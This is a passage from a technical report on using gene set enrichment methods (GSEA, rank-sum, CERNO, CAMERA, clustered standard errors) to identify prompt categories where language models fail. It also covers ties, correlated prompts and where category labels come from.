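Small categories get higher enrichment scores by chance, because each member moves the sum further. With equal steps, the average size of a chance score is about 0.87 divided by the square root of K(N − K)/N. In the invented evaluation of 2,000 prompts, that average is 0.06 for arithmetic (200 members), 0.10 for unit conversion (80 members) and 0.22 for a category of 15. A score of 0.2 would therefore be striking for arithmetic, but it is below the chance average for the category of 15.

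GSEA therefore shuffles the data many times and divides the observed score by the average shuffled score of the same sign. The resulting normalised enrichment score would be about 3.1 and 0.9 for these two categories. It can be used to compare categories within one analysis, but not across analyses that shuffle differently. In an example from the GSEA user guide, a gene set's enrichment score stayed at 0.123, but its normalised score was 0.37 when the software shuffled the original data and 0.42 when it shuffled the ranked list. The choice of what to shuffle also matters a great deal for the p-value.

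By default, the software also leaves out sets with fewer than 15 or more than 500 members. The upper limit is easy to overlook in an evaluation, where a broad category such as "mathematics" could have well over 500 prompts.

### Which prompts produce the score

The leading edge of a category is the set of members at or before the peak of the running sum. In the ten-prompt example with equal steps, it contains the members at ranks 1, 2 and 4. The member at rank 7 is after the peak, so it does not contribute to the score. For a negative score, the leading edge is the set of members after the lowest point.

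Subramanian and colleagues used leading edges to find out why three signalling pathways had scored highly, or nearly so, in cancer cells with a mutated p53 gene. The leading edges contained 16, 11 and 13 genes, and all three included the same four genes from a smaller pathway. An evaluator could compare the leading edges of prompt categories in the same way. If "arithmetic" and "recipes" both score highly and their leading edges consist mostly of the same questions about cups and grams, both scores probably reflect one weakness.

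A leading edge is also useful as a list of the prompts most worth reading. But it isn't separate evidence of a weakness, because GSEA selects it from the results, and even a random category has a leading edge full of failures.

### What to rank prompts by

**Failure rate over repeated attempts** is the most direct choice. Repeated attempts by one model are like what biologists call technical replicates, several measurements of the same sample, and the GSEA FAQ says to average these before the analysis. If the model truly fails a prompt half the time, the failure rate measured from ten attempts is typically off by about 16 percentage points. This noise makes the ranking less accurate but doesn't favour any category.

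A score from an LLM judge requires fewer attempts per prompt, because a single attempt can earn partial credit, but the judge's errors may depend on the category. If the judge is poor at unit conversion, it may give full marks to wrong answers, and that category will rank lower on the list than it should. The judges of news summaries in Haldar and colleagues' study rated on a scale of 1 to 5, which also leaves many prompts tied.

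Another option is the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference answer. It is continuous, so ties are rare, and it needs only one pass through the model, but it requires access to the model's probabilities. It is also an imperfect measure of failure, because a model can have a high loss on a prompt that it answers correctly in different words. Total loss grows with the length of the reference answer, so categories with long answers would rank high regardless of the model's ability. Dividing by length helps, but some text, such as proper names, is still harder to predict.

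Ranking prompts by the difference between two models' failure rates is closest to what biologists do, since they usually rank genes by the difference between two conditions. If the score is the new model's failure rate minus the old one's, prompts that the new model fails more often are at the top, prompts that it fails less often are at the bottom, and zero is in the middle, as weighted GSEA assumes. However, the test finds regressions and misses weaknesses that the models share, because a category that both models fail badly will sit in the middle of the list.

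### Why one pass/fail run is not enough

With one attempt per prompt, the invented evaluation has 300 prompts with a score of 1 and 1,700 with a score of 0. The order within each group is arbitrary, but it affects the running sum. If the file lists arithmetic prompts first within each group, the unweighted sum reaches 0.86, which could make arithmetic look like the model's greatest weakness. If the file lists them last, the sum falls to −0.76, which could make arithmetic look like one of its greatest strengths.

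The solution is to update the sum only once for each group of tied prompts. With pass/fail results, that leaves a single point to look at, the boundary between the failures and the passes. If the model fails n prompts in total and k of them belong to the category, the score there is:

k/K − (n − k)/(N − K)

For pass/fail results, the GSEA score is the category's failure rate minus the failure rate of all other prompts. For arithmetic it is 48/200 − 252/1,800, or 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10, calculated entirely from the two-by-two table. When the table's totals are fixed, the score rises with the number of failures in the category, so running GSEA with shuffled category labels gives the same p-value as a one-sided Fisher's exact test.

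The default weighting makes the enrichment score nearly useless here. With p = 1, passed prompts have no weight, so every category with at least one failure has P_hit = 1 at the boundary. Arithmetic would score 0.86, but another category of 200 prompts with only one failure would score 0.83. The p-value still separates them, but the enrichment scores alone make them look about equally bad.

Standard software is not designed for ties. Birger and Eby state that the list must not contain duplicate values, because these may lead to "erroneous results". The program fgsea has warned about ties since version 1.5.2, according to its *NEWS*. In *Tied Ranks in fgsea*, a support forum thread, a user reports ties in 73.72% of a gene list, and someone replies that this would worry them very much. That many ties would be normal in an evaluation. With six attempts per prompt, there are only seven possible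 failure rates, so nearly all of 2,000 prompts would be tied, most of them at zero if the model is strong. An evaluator can either write a short script that processes each tied group in one step or use a test that handles ties better.

### Rank-sum, CERNO and fgsea

The rank-sum test, also known as the Wilcoxon or Mann–Whitney test, adds up the ranks of the category's members and tests whether the total is lower than expected by chance. In the ten-prompt example, the total is 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 = 14, while the average for a random category of four is 22. Tied prompts each get the average of the ranks they occupy, and statistical packages correct the p-value for ties. On pass/fail data, the corrected test approximates Fisher's test.

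CERNO, short for Coincident Extreme Ranks in Numerical Observations, gives extra influence to the members near the top. Zyla, Marczyk and colleagues (2019), in *Gene set enrichment for reproducible science*, give its formula, with r_i as the rank of each member:

F = −2 × Σ ln(r_i / N), summed over the K members

If the ranks are random, F approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 2K degrees of freedom, so the test needs no shuffling and fits in a spreadsheet. Here is how the tests compare on the ten prompts:

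| Test | Result | Random placements at least as extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Over-representation, failure = wrong more than half the time | 3 of the 4 failures | 25 of 210 (12%) |
| Over-representation, failure = wrong at least half the time | 3 of the 5 failures | 55 of 210 (26%) |
| GSEA with equal steps | peak of 0.583 | 31 of 210 (15%) |
| Rank-sum | total of 14 | 12 of 210 (6%) |
| CERNO | F = 10.4 | 9 of 210 (4%) |

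Moving the cut-off by a single prompt doubles the over-representation p-value. The order of the three rank-based tests in the table is specific to this example. The rank-sum test works well when most members have shifted somewhat towards the top, and badly when a category is split between high and low ranks. If the members were at ranks 1, 2, 8 and 9, their ranks would add up to 20, close to the chance average, but the running sum would peak at 0.5. According to the GSEA FAQ, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is preferable because it needs fewer high-ranking members to produce a good score. Broad benchmark categories are often split like this, with one kind of question that the model can't do and several that it can.

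Benchmarks on gene data don't settle which test is best. According to the documentation of BioQC, a package built around the rank-sum test, that test performs as well as or better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the t-test. Zyla and colleagues compared CERNO with eight other methods on 38 microarray datasets, each from a disease with a known target pathway that a good method should find. CERNO also gave the most reproducible results across six studies of the same kidney cancer. In the overall ranking it shared the top places with over-representation analysis and PADOG, a method that gives less weight to genes found in many sets. Some of the same researchers develop the software package that implements CERNO, so its good results deserve somewhat less weight. This concern doesn't apply to over-representation analysis, and its strong result is a reason for caution about the large advantage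 in recall that Ziemann and colleagues found for fgsea in simulations.

CERNO's chi-square approximation can give very inaccurate p-values on evaluations. On the ten prompts it gives 0.24, although only 4% of placements are as extreme, because it assumes a long list. Ties are a bigger problem. If the 300 failures in the invented evaluation share their average rank and the 1,700 passes share theirs, the approximation gives a p-value of about 0.28 for arithmetic, compared with 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ from Fisher's test. Shuffling the category labels and recomputing F each time fixes this, but it gives up the approximation, which is the test's main convenience.

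Shuffling is slow when there are many categories, because ordinary GSEA on a ranked list draws thousands of random sets for each one. fgsea, described in *Fast gene set enrichment analysis* (Korotkevich, Sukhov and Sergushichev, 2019), draws the random sets once, at the size of the largest category, and uses the first K members of each set for a category of size K. On 700 pathways with 10,000 random sets, this took about 4 seconds instead of 420 and gave the same p-values apart from random noise.

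fgsea estimates very small p-values in stages. It draws a batch of random sets, discards those scoring below the median and replaces them with copies of those above. It then randomly swaps members in and out of each set, keeping a swap only if the set's score stays above that median. About one random set in four would reach the new median, about one in eight the next, and so on until the median passes the observed score. Korotkevich and colleagues obtained p-values as low as 10⁻²⁶ this way in ten seconds, and checked the method against an exact calculation.

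An evaluation with 2,000 prompts and 30 categories doesn't need fgsea's speed, but it might need its precision. With 1,000 shuffles, ordinary GSEA can't resolve p-values below about 0.001, and a p-value of 0.001 may not remain significant after correction for many categories. For weighted failure rates, fgsea's one-sided option is the better choice. Failure rates are never negative, so nearly all random sets get positive scores, and fgsea returns no p-value if fewer than ten random sets have a score of the same sign as the category's. If the prompts in a category tend to fail together, a more precise p-value is not more trustworthy.

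### Token Set Enrichment Analysis

Bloom and Lin (2024) have already applied GSEA to a language model in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, but they tested sets of tokens (the words and pieces of words a model reads and writes) rather than sets of prompts. They wanted to know what individual features in GPT-2 small do. The features came from a sparse autoencoder applied to layer 8, and each corresponds to a direction in the model's internal activity. Multiplying that direction by the model's output weights shows how much the feature raises or lowers the chance of each token coming next. These values rank the whole vocabulary for each feature, and because they are continuous, ties are not a concern.

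They then made sets of tokens and computed a running-sum score for each set on the 5,000 features with the most skewed output weights. Some sets came from spelling rules, such as tokens that start with a space (33,135 tokens) or consist of capital letters (2,775). An automatic part-of-speech tagger supplied others, including past participles (2,007) and past-tense verbs (216). They also used lists of the 300 most common names for boys and for girls.

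Several of the high scores led to a better understanding of a feature. Feature 89 seemed to promote two-letter capitals after a space, judging by the ten tokens it raised most. But it scored highly for the set of all-capital tokens, and a plot of the full distribution showed that it promoted capitalised tokens in general. Feature 5382 had the highest score among the verb sets, for verbs ending in "-ing". A few tokens in that set were far down the list, but these were words like "Viking" and "String" that the tagger had mislabelled as verbs, so the feature was more accurate than the category labels.

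Other high scores were misleading. Feature 2896 scored well for boys' names and poorly for girls' names, but when Bloom and Lin looked closer, it didn't seem to be about names. It often fired on punctuation after "he" or "his", promoted titles such as "Mr", and suppressed words associated with women. Feature 18006 scored highly for both past participles and past-tense verbs. Many English verbs use the same form for both, such as "pledged", so a test on words out of context can't separate the two sets. A fair comparison would use only tokens that belong to one set, such as "began" and "begun", but Bloom and Lin did not run one. An evaluator whose categories of prompts overlap has the same problem.

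Bloom and Lin computed no p-values because they considered that level of rigour premature. They labelled the top three features for each set and say that anyone who applies the method at scale should estimate a false discovery rate. Omitting the p-values also left the scores unadjusted for set size, and their sets differ in size by a factor of 150. With equal steps and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a chance score would average about 0.06 for the past-tense verbs and 0.008 for the tokens that start with a space. They noticed that some sets consistently scored higher than others but doubted that size explained it, because base-form verbs, a small set, did not stand out. Normalising the scores would have shown whether it did. The unnormalised scores are good for choosing which features to inspect, which is mostly how Bloom and Lin used them, but they don't show that any one match is better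 than chance.

Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-Cell RNA-seq Foundation Models*, also used GSEA to interpret features from sparse autoencoders, but in models trained on gene activity in single cells. They again ranked genes, using an attribution score that measures how much each gene matters to a feature. To compute it, they took a cell in which the feature was active, replaced one gene's activity with its value in a similar cell where the feature was inactive, and recorded how far the feature's activation dropped. GSEA then tested the ranked genes against biological processes from the Gene Ontology.

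In both models studied, scGPT and scVI, features matched known processes more often than individual neurons did. An immunologist who judged 20 of each without knowing which was which also found the features easier to interpret. Still, nearly half of the features had no clear interpretation from either the immunologist or GSEA. The gene sets were also very small, with the average process containing only 3.6 of the 1,200 genes that scGPT reads, when the usual minimum for this kind of test is 15. The comparison with neurons is more convincing than any single match, because the neurons were tested with the same small sets.

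## Correlated prompts and what the p-value means

Most of the p-values so far come from comparing the observed result with what we would expect if the category labels were assigned to prompts at random. Fisher's test does this with a formula, and GSEA does it by shuffling the labels. Both tests treat each prompt as independent evidence. If the 80 unit conversion prompts in the invented evaluation are variations on a handful of problems, they provide much less evidence than 80 independent prompts would, and the p-value of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ is too small.

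Biologists have the same problem, because the expression levels of related genes tend to rise and fall together. Much of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets* (Goeman and Bühlmann, 2007), which separates the choice of null hypothesis from the choice of what to shuffle.

### Competitive and self-contained nulls

The competitive null hypothesis is that the genes in a set are altered no more often than the genes outside it. The self-contained null hypothesis is that no gene in the set is altered, regardless of the genes outside it.

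For an evaluation, the competitive null is that the model fails prompts in a category no more often than prompts outside it. Fisher's test and the rank-based tests on one model all test this null. Taken literally, the self-contained null would be that the model never fails a prompt in the category, which a single failure refutes. An evaluator therefore needs a fixed standard, such as a failure rate of 20%, and *EvalTree* uses such a threshold. The model fails 24% of arithmetic prompts, which is significantly worse than its failure rate on the other prompts but not significantly worse than 20% (p is about 0.09 if the prompts are independent). It fails 40% of unit conversion prompts, which is worse than both. When the evaluation compares two models, the self-contained null is that no prompt in the category has a different failure rate under the new model, which is closer to the biological null.

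Goeman and Bühlmann prefer self-contained tests because they are nearly always more powerful and work on a single gene or on all the genes at once. A competitive test of the whole genome has no other genes to compare it with. Another drawback of competitive tests is that one category's result depends on all the others. If the model in the invented evaluation also failed 24% of the non-arithmetic prompts, a competitive test would no longer flag arithmetic, although the model would still fail the same 48 arithmetic problems.

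On the other hand, a self-contained test can reject too easily. Goeman and Bühlmann give the example of cancerous and normal tissue, which differ so much that almost every gene set may contain altered genes. The same is likely when a developer replaces a model with a much stronger one. Some failure rates will change in every category, so the test may list every category, which doesn't help the developer decide what to look at.

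### What to shuffle

The meaning of a small p-value depends on whether a biologist shuffles the genes or the patients' diagnoses, because a p-value concerns repeats of the experiment. A small p-value from shuffling diagnoses means the same pattern should appear in new patients. Shuffling genes instead tests whether the pattern should appear in the same patients with a new set of genes, and no biologist repeats an experiment that way. Goeman and Bühlmann mention a method whose designers said it could produce meaningful results from a single pair of samples. They reply that the result would hold for that pair but would not be evidence about another pair. They want analysts to stop shuffling genes altogether.

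Half of this objection doesn't apply to evaluations, because evaluators want to know how the same model would do on new prompts. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) builds a statistical framework on that idea, treating the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from an unseen "super-population" of questions. Shuffling category labels over prompts is consistent with this view, and it is always possible, even with one model. But the result applies only to that model, and the next version may have no trouble with arithmetic.

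Shuffling model labels requires two groups of models, such as five trained with a new method and five trained without it. Ten models can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/252, or about 0.004, even if the real split gives the most extreme result. With four models in each group, the minimum is 1/70, or about 0.014. *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* warns that shuffling labels performs poorly with about seven samples or fewer per group. The models should also be independent of one another, and five releases from one developer are unlikely to be.

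Repeated runs of one model are no substitute for testing more prompts or more models. Miller splits the variance of a benchmark score into a part that comes from which questions are in the benchmark and a part that comes from the model's randomness in answering them. Extra runs reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Collecting four answers per question instead of one halves the total variance, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Shuffling labels between ten runs of one model and ten of another would be a valid test of whether the two models differ on these exact prompts, but it would give no information about other prompts or other models.

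### How correlation inflates the result

The other half of Goeman and Bühlmann's objection applies to prompts as much as to genes: shuffling them assumes that they are independent. When prompts fail independently, the variance of a category's failure count is the sum of the prompts' separate variances. When they tend to fail together, every pair adds a little more. For m prompts with an average correlation of r between pairs, the variance grows by a factor called the variance inflation factor (VIF):

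VIF = 1 + (m − 1) × r

With 80 prompts and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 79 × 0.05 = 4.95. A correlation of 0.05 is hard to notice between two prompts, but 80 prompts form 3,160 pairs, and their combined effect is that the category provides only about as much information as 16 independent prompts. Unit conversion has 20 more failures than expected, which is 6.2 standard deviations. Dividing this z-score by the square root of 4.95 reduces it to 2.8, which gives a p-value of about 0.003, or 0.007 if the calculation starts from the exact p-value instead of the normal curve.

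Correlation inflates the variance more in large categories. At the same correlation, the 200 arithmetic prompts have a VIF of 10.95, and their z-score drops from 3.7 to 1.1, which is not evidence of an effect. A test that ignores correlation will therefore tend to produce false findings about broad subjects.

Goeman and Bühlmann measured the effect of correlation by simulating 500,000 sets of 100 genes, in which no gene differed between the two groups of subjects. With a cut-off of 0.001, the hypergeometric test flagged 0.06% of the sets when the genes were uncorrelated and 4.9% when the correlation within each set was 0.5. At that correlation, it still flagged 1.8% with a cut-off of one in a million. The error is proportionally largest for the smallest p-values, which analysts trust most.

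Correlations of 0.1 did almost no harm in that simulation, but they were between the genes' activity levels, and the correlation between two genes' chances of landing on the list is lower. Wu and Smyth (2012), in *Camera*, tested methods that use the scores directly. With a correlation of only 0.05 within a set of 100 genes, four existing competitive tests gave false positives 24% to 28% of the time at a cut-off of 1%. The formula predicts about 29%.

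### Evidence from real gene data

Ignoring the correlation between genes can produce many false positives. Some statisticians thought the problem was small enough to ignore, and a 2009 proposal recommended replacing GSEA with a simple t-test that assumes independent genes. Tamayo, Steinhardt and colleagues (2011), in *The Limitations of Simple Gene Set Enrichment Analysis Assuming Gene Independence*, compared the two methods on 50 datasets, shuffling the diagnoses 1,000 times in each so that any significant gene set would be a false positive. On a pancreas dataset, the t-test reported 20.1% of all gene sets as significant at a false discovery rate of 5%, while GSEA reported practically none. The variance of the t-test's score was 4.12, when it should have been 1.

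They then shuffled the genes as well, which destroyed the correlations, and the t-test's false positives disappeared. This is good evidence that the correlations caused them. The team included developers of GSEA defending their own method, but Gatti, Barry and colleagues (2010), in *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway*, had already found much the same on 202 datasets with an ordinary test on two-by-two tables. With a strict correction that should have produced a false finding in at most 5% of shuffled datasets, the actual rate was often above 50%. Computing the p-values by shuffling the samples controlled the rate.

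Gatti and colleagues also found that correlations within a gene set were much the same from one experiment to the next, so they were mostly a property of the gene set and not of the disease under study. Yet they noticed that researchers often take this correlation as support for a finding, reasoning that so many related genes can't be on the list by chance. An evaluator could make the same mistake by treating ten failures from one template as ten separate confirmations of a weakness, when one awkward phrase in the template may have caused them all.

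The false findings can also look sensible. Brain atlases record the activity of thousands of genes at many places in the brain, and researchers use them to find gene categories whose activity matches another map, such as the density of a type of cell. In *Overcoming false-positive gene-category enrichment*, Fulcher, Arnatkeviciute and Fornito (2021) replaced that other map with random numbers 10,000 times. When they also scrambled the gene data, the average category was significant for 0.002% of the random maps. With the real gene data, the figure was 1.5% in mice (875 times higher) and 1.0% in humans (582 times higher).

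These averages are still low, because the tests corrected for the number of categories. But the false positives were concentrated in a few categories, some of which matched more than 20% of the random maps. The worst were mostly categories that a neuroscientist would expect to find, such as learning and synapse regulation. They had high false-positive rates because their genes have strongly correlated activity across the brain. In a survey of published analyses, Fulcher and colleagues found that researchers most often reported the categories with the highest false-positive rates.

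To solve this, they compare each category's score with its scores on random maps. Nine of their 14 analyses of real maps had significant categories when they shuffled genes. Only one did when they used random maps instead, and none did when the random maps were as smooth as real ones.

The one survivor, the density of inhibitory neurons, shows that random maps can mislead too. Testing it against random maps gave 149 significant categories, while shuffling genes gave only 8. The density map followed the dominant pattern of gene activity in the cortex, so genes of all kinds matched it better than they matched random numbers. An evaluator would have the same problem if they scored each prompt by how closely its failures across 30 models track the models' size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so nearly every category would track size more closely than it tracks random numbers. The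 evaluator could find the categories that depend on size more than most only by comparing them with other prompts.

### Combining the two kinds of shuffling

Efron and Tibshirani (2007), in *On Testing the Significance of Sets of Genes*, had already argued that analysts need both comparisons. They took breast cancer data from 15 samples and created 129 sets of 25 randomly chosen genes. When they computed p-values by shuffling the samples, 113 of the 129 random sets counted as enriched at a false discovery rate of 10%. The scores of individual genes were more spread out in the real data than in the shuffled data, so almost any set of genes looked unusual.

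They correct for this with restandardisation. The analyst standardises a set's score using the mean and standard deviation of all the genes' scores, does the same in every shuffled dataset, and compares the real score with the shuffled ones. Shuffling preserves the correlations between genes, and standardising accounts for the other genes' scores. A comparison of two groups of models needs a similar correction when one group is better on prompts of all kinds.

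They also proposed the maxmean statistic as an alternative to GSEA's running sum. It adds up the positive and negative scores in a set separately, divides each total by the number of genes in the set, and keeps the one with the larger absolute value. If 99 genes score −0.5 and one scores 10, the negative scores give 0.495 and the positive score gives 0.1, so the one extreme gene doesn't determine the result. In a simulation where half of a set's genes rose and half fell, the average p-value was 0.59 for the plain mean, 0.23 for GSEA and 0.02 for maxmean. Maxmean could be useful when the score is the difference between two models' failure rates, since a new model may fix some of a category's prompts and break others. For a single model's failure rates, maxmean equals the mean, because no rate is negative.

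### The case for competitive tests

Wu and Smyth accept that correlation invalidates the usual p-values, but they disagree with Goeman and Bühlmann about the remedy. Shuffling samples requires many samples, and it also changes the null hypothesis to one in which no gene is altered. Rejecting that hypothesis doesn't establish that one gene set is more altered than the rest, which is usually what the biologist wanted to know. Goeman and Bühlmann also consider GSEA an awkward hybrid for this reason. They conclude that biologists should give up competitive tests, whereas Wu and Smyth keep the competitive hypothesis and correct the variance.

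For evaluations of a single model, Wu and Smyth's argument seems stronger. Nobody doubts that the model fails some arithmetic prompts, and a developer with limited time needs to know where the model does worst. A self-contained test makes more sense when the model has to meet a standard, such as a maximum failure rate in a contract.

Wu and Smyth's method, CAMERA (Correlation Adjusted MEan RAnk), compares the average score inside a set with the average outside it. *A comparative study of topology-based pathway enrichment analysis methods* writes out the statistic, which in this report's notation is:

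t = (mean inside − mean outside) / (s × √(VIF/m + 1/(N − m)))

Here, s is the standard deviation of the scores within the two groups, and N is the total number of genes or prompts. With a VIF of 1, this is the ordinary two-sample t-test. CAMERA estimates the correlation from how the genes in the set vary together across samples, after removing the effect of the experimental conditions. With only eight samples, CAMERA had a false-positive rate of 0.9% in the simulation where the older tests had rates of 24% to 28%.

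The VIF estimate is rough, though. With 20 models in two groups, its standard error would be about a third of its value by Wu and Smyth's approximation. CAMERA also assumes that all genes in a set have the same variance, which *Quantitative set analysis for gene expression* finds untrue of most gene sets. It would be untrue of most prompt categories too, because results vary far more on a prompt that half the models fail than on one that hardly any fail.

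The correction can also hide real effects. *Recurrent functional misinterpretation of RNA-seq data caused by sample-specific gene length bias* applied CAMERA to seven datasets in which a test that assumes independence had found both a true and a false gene set. CAMERA removed the false one in all seven but missed the true one in two.

Perhaps for this reason, many analysts don't estimate the correlation. Wu and Smyth changed the default in their software from an estimate for each set to a preset value. RDocumentation's *limma* page suggests 0.01, as a compromise between strict error control and rankings that biologists can interpret. This value is a convention and may be far from the true correlation for a given set. *Dietary Responses in the Diabetic Brain*, a recent study, used 0.01, 0.05 and estimated correlations on its three diabetes datasets. Evaluators could do the same to see whether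 a finding depends on the assumed correlation.

They may have little choice, because CAMERA can't estimate a correlation from one model. If a model fails 32 of 80 unit conversion prompts, the prompts might be independent with a failure rate of 40%, or they might share some quirk that made this model fail. One model's results fit both explanations equally well. The analyst has to estimate the correlation from other models, or from groups of related prompts within the category.

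### How often prompts fail together

The best recent figures on related prompts come from *Humanity's First Exam*, in which Kelly and colleagues arranged the 544 prompts in families of four. Each family has an original prompt and three variants that keep its logic but change details such as names or layout. For the 12 strongest models, the correlation within families was only 0.09 to 0.20. If prompts from different families are independent, these correlations give a VIF of 1.3 to 1.6 for families of four.

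The table applies several assumptions to the invented evaluation. A z-score above 1.6 corresponds to a one-sided p-value below 0.05.

| Assumed correlation | Arithmetic: VIF | Arithmetic: z-score | Unit conversion: VIF | Unit conversion: z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3.7 | 1 | 6.2 |
| 0.20 within families of four, none between | 1.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 between all pairs in the category | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 4.7 |
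| 0.05 between all pairs in the category | 11.0 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 2.8 |

A correlation of 0.20 among siblings affects the p-value less than a correlation of 0.01 across the whole category, because each prompt has only three siblings. So if the families in *Humanity's First Exam* are typical, both findings hold. The finding about unit conversion holds in every row.

The low correlation also makes category-level findings harder to interpret. If a model lacked a skill, it should fail all four versions of a problem that needs it. But for the 12 strongest models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failures had them on exactly one prompt, and the model solved the other three on all six attempts. Two arithmetic prompts picked at random have much less in common than two versions of the same problem. If even those versions rarely fail together, a category with a 24% failure rate probably contains many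 individually tricky prompts, and it would be wrong to conclude that the model can't do arithmetic. The test's result, that the model fails arithmetic prompts more often than others, would still be correct.

Different models often fail the same prompts within a family. In families that at least three of the 18 models failed, the worst prompt accounted for 61% of the failed attempts on average, compared with the 43% expected if each model's failures had fallen on a random member of the family. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, which accounted for 78 failed attempts, while the other three prompts accounted for 11 in total. This suggests that something about the particular wording or image causes the failure. It is also a reason to be careful about using models as the unit of sampling, because testing more models to confirm a finding may only confirm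 that one prompt is odd.

These correlations may not hold for other benchmarks. Kelly and colleagues kept a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it, which removed families whose variants were all easy and probably lowered the correlation. On the other hand, some of the measured correlation must come from real differences between categories, because the models did worse on visual families in general. An enrichment test is meant to detect those differences, so a correction shouldn't remove that part of the correlation.

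### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators can deal with related prompts without estimating a single correlation for the whole category. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, a technique from the social sciences. A cluster is a group of questions that entered the benchmark together, such as all the questions about one passage. The formula starts from the ordinary standard error and adds a term for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

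SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here SE₀ is the ordinary standard error, n is the number of questions, sᵢ is the score on question i and s̄ is the average score. The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same cluster. The extra terms roughly cancel if scores within a cluster are unrelated, while each cluster counts as one observation if its scores are identical.

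Miller computed clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. For DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test, and 1.88 for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Squaring these ratios gives variance inflation factors of about 9.3, 1.2 and 3.5. The MGSM factor implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same question, which is above the range in *Humanity's First Exam*. The inflation evidently depends a lot on how the designers produced the questions, so an evaluator should measure it on the benchmark in use.

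To test a category this way, an analyst would compute a clustered standard error for the difference between its failure rate and that of the other prompts. The clusters, for example templates or passages, have to be smaller than the category, and there have to be many of them. The eight problem structures behind *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* are too few for a reliable standard error. Bowyer and colleagues object to standard errors based on the normal curve for any evaluation with fewer than a few hundred questions. One of their examples is a benchmark of 20 questions, and a correlation of 0.05 leaves unit conversion with the equivalent of only 16 independent prompts.

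With fewer clusters, it may be simpler to shuffle whole families. Suppose the 2,000 invented prompts form 500 families of four, and each family belongs to a single category. The analyst repeatedly gives the label "unit conversion" to 20 random families, rather than 80 random prompts, and counts how often those families contain at least 32 failures. Prompts from the same family stay together, so the p-value accounts for their correlation without an estimate of it. Kelly and colleagues similarly calculate most of their margins of error by resampling families instead of prompts.

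*evalci* (2026), a Python library, calculates clustered and paired standard errors from a table of individual results. It wrongly attributes Miller's threefold increase to sampling the same question repeatedly. Miller got that figure from different questions about the same passage, so an analyst who clusters only the repeated attempts at each prompt would miss the dependence that Miller measured.

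## Where the categories come from and how reliable the labels are

So far we have assumed that 80 of the invented prompts ask for a unit conversion. In a real evaluation, somebody has to decide this for each prompt, and the test result depends on when they decide and how often they are wrong.

### Four sources of categories

Benchmark authors usually sort their prompts into subject fields, and some also tag the abilities each prompt needs. They do this before anyone tests a model, so the labels can't depend on the results. But Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-Offs of Foundation Models* that tagging by hand gets more expensive as benchmarks grow larger and harder. Authors therefore tag few abilities, and each benchmark has its own scheme, which makes it hard to pool prompts from several benchmarks.

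Moayeri and colleagues get their labels from a language model instead. GPT-4o writes a step-by-step solution to each prompt and names the skill used in each step at several levels of detail. For a question about sheet music, these names range from "perception" down to "treble clef recognition". A program then groups the prompts that share a skill into "skill-slices". They got 128,000 distinct skill names from 46,000 prompts in 12 benchmarks. After they merged near-duplicates, 332 skills had at least 100 prompts each. An earlier method, QualEval (Murahari and colleagues, 2023), also uses a language model to sort an existing dataset into groups, but for a narrower range of tasks.

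| Source of categories | Fixed before the results? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Subject fields set by benchmark authors | Yes | Coarse, and different in each benchmark |
| Skill tags written by a language model | Yes, if the labeller never sees the tested model's answers | Wrong or missing tags |
| Trees built by clustering, as in *EvalTree* | Yes, if the clustering uses only the prompts | Clusters may follow topic or wording instead of skill |
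| Concepts read from a model's internals, such as sparse autoencoder features | Only if they come from the prompt and not from the model's answer | Many have no clear meaning |

GPT-4o, whose solutions list the skills, was also among the models that Moayeri and colleagues evaluated. When it misreads a problem, its solution may list skills that the problem doesn't need, which would tie the skill tags to its own failures. The effect is probably small, because the share of relevant skills was about the same whether or not GPT-4o had answered correctly.

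The tags also predict results on prompts that played no part in measuring the skills. Three models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) had overall accuracies within half a percentage point of each other. Moayeri and colleagues sent each prompt to whichever model had done best on that prompt's skills in the rest of the collection, and accuracy rose by up to 3.2%. In another check, they wrote short questions that each tested a single skill and asked each question five times. A model's answers contradicted each other more often on skills where its accuracy was low.

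### Categories of input and types of error

"Unit conversion" can refer to a category of input or a type of error. The category of input contains all 80 prompts that ask for a conversion, including the 48 that the model gets right. The type of error is converting units incorrectly, so it can only include prompts the model failed.

In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) present ErrorMap, a method for sorting model errors into categories. ErrorMap gives a language model each wrong answer along with the prompt, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. The language model lists the steps a correct answer needs, finds the first major mistake and gives it a short label. It then groups the labels into broader categories. They applied ErrorMap to about 7,000 failures, sampled from 83 models on 35 datasets, to create ErrorAtlas, a catalogue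 of 17 error categories. The most common, "Missing Required Element", covers 15.6% of the sampled failures, and "Unit Conversion Error" covers 1.8%.

These labels can't go into an enrichment test because passed prompts can't receive them, so there is no background set. Suppose ErrorMap labelled 20 of the 300 failures in the invented example as unit conversion errors. That row of the two-by-two table would have 20 failures and no passes. Fold enrichment would be 6.7, the highest possible value, and the p-value would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Any other error type with 20 members would get the same result, even if someone had picked the 20 failures at random.

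Ashury-Tahan and colleagues study errors because an input category shows where a model fails but not why. For example, a model can fail a unit conversion prompt because it ignored the required format. In three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH), they found that about 44% of the errors had little to do with reasoning. Many of these were miscalculations, miscounts or incomplete answers.

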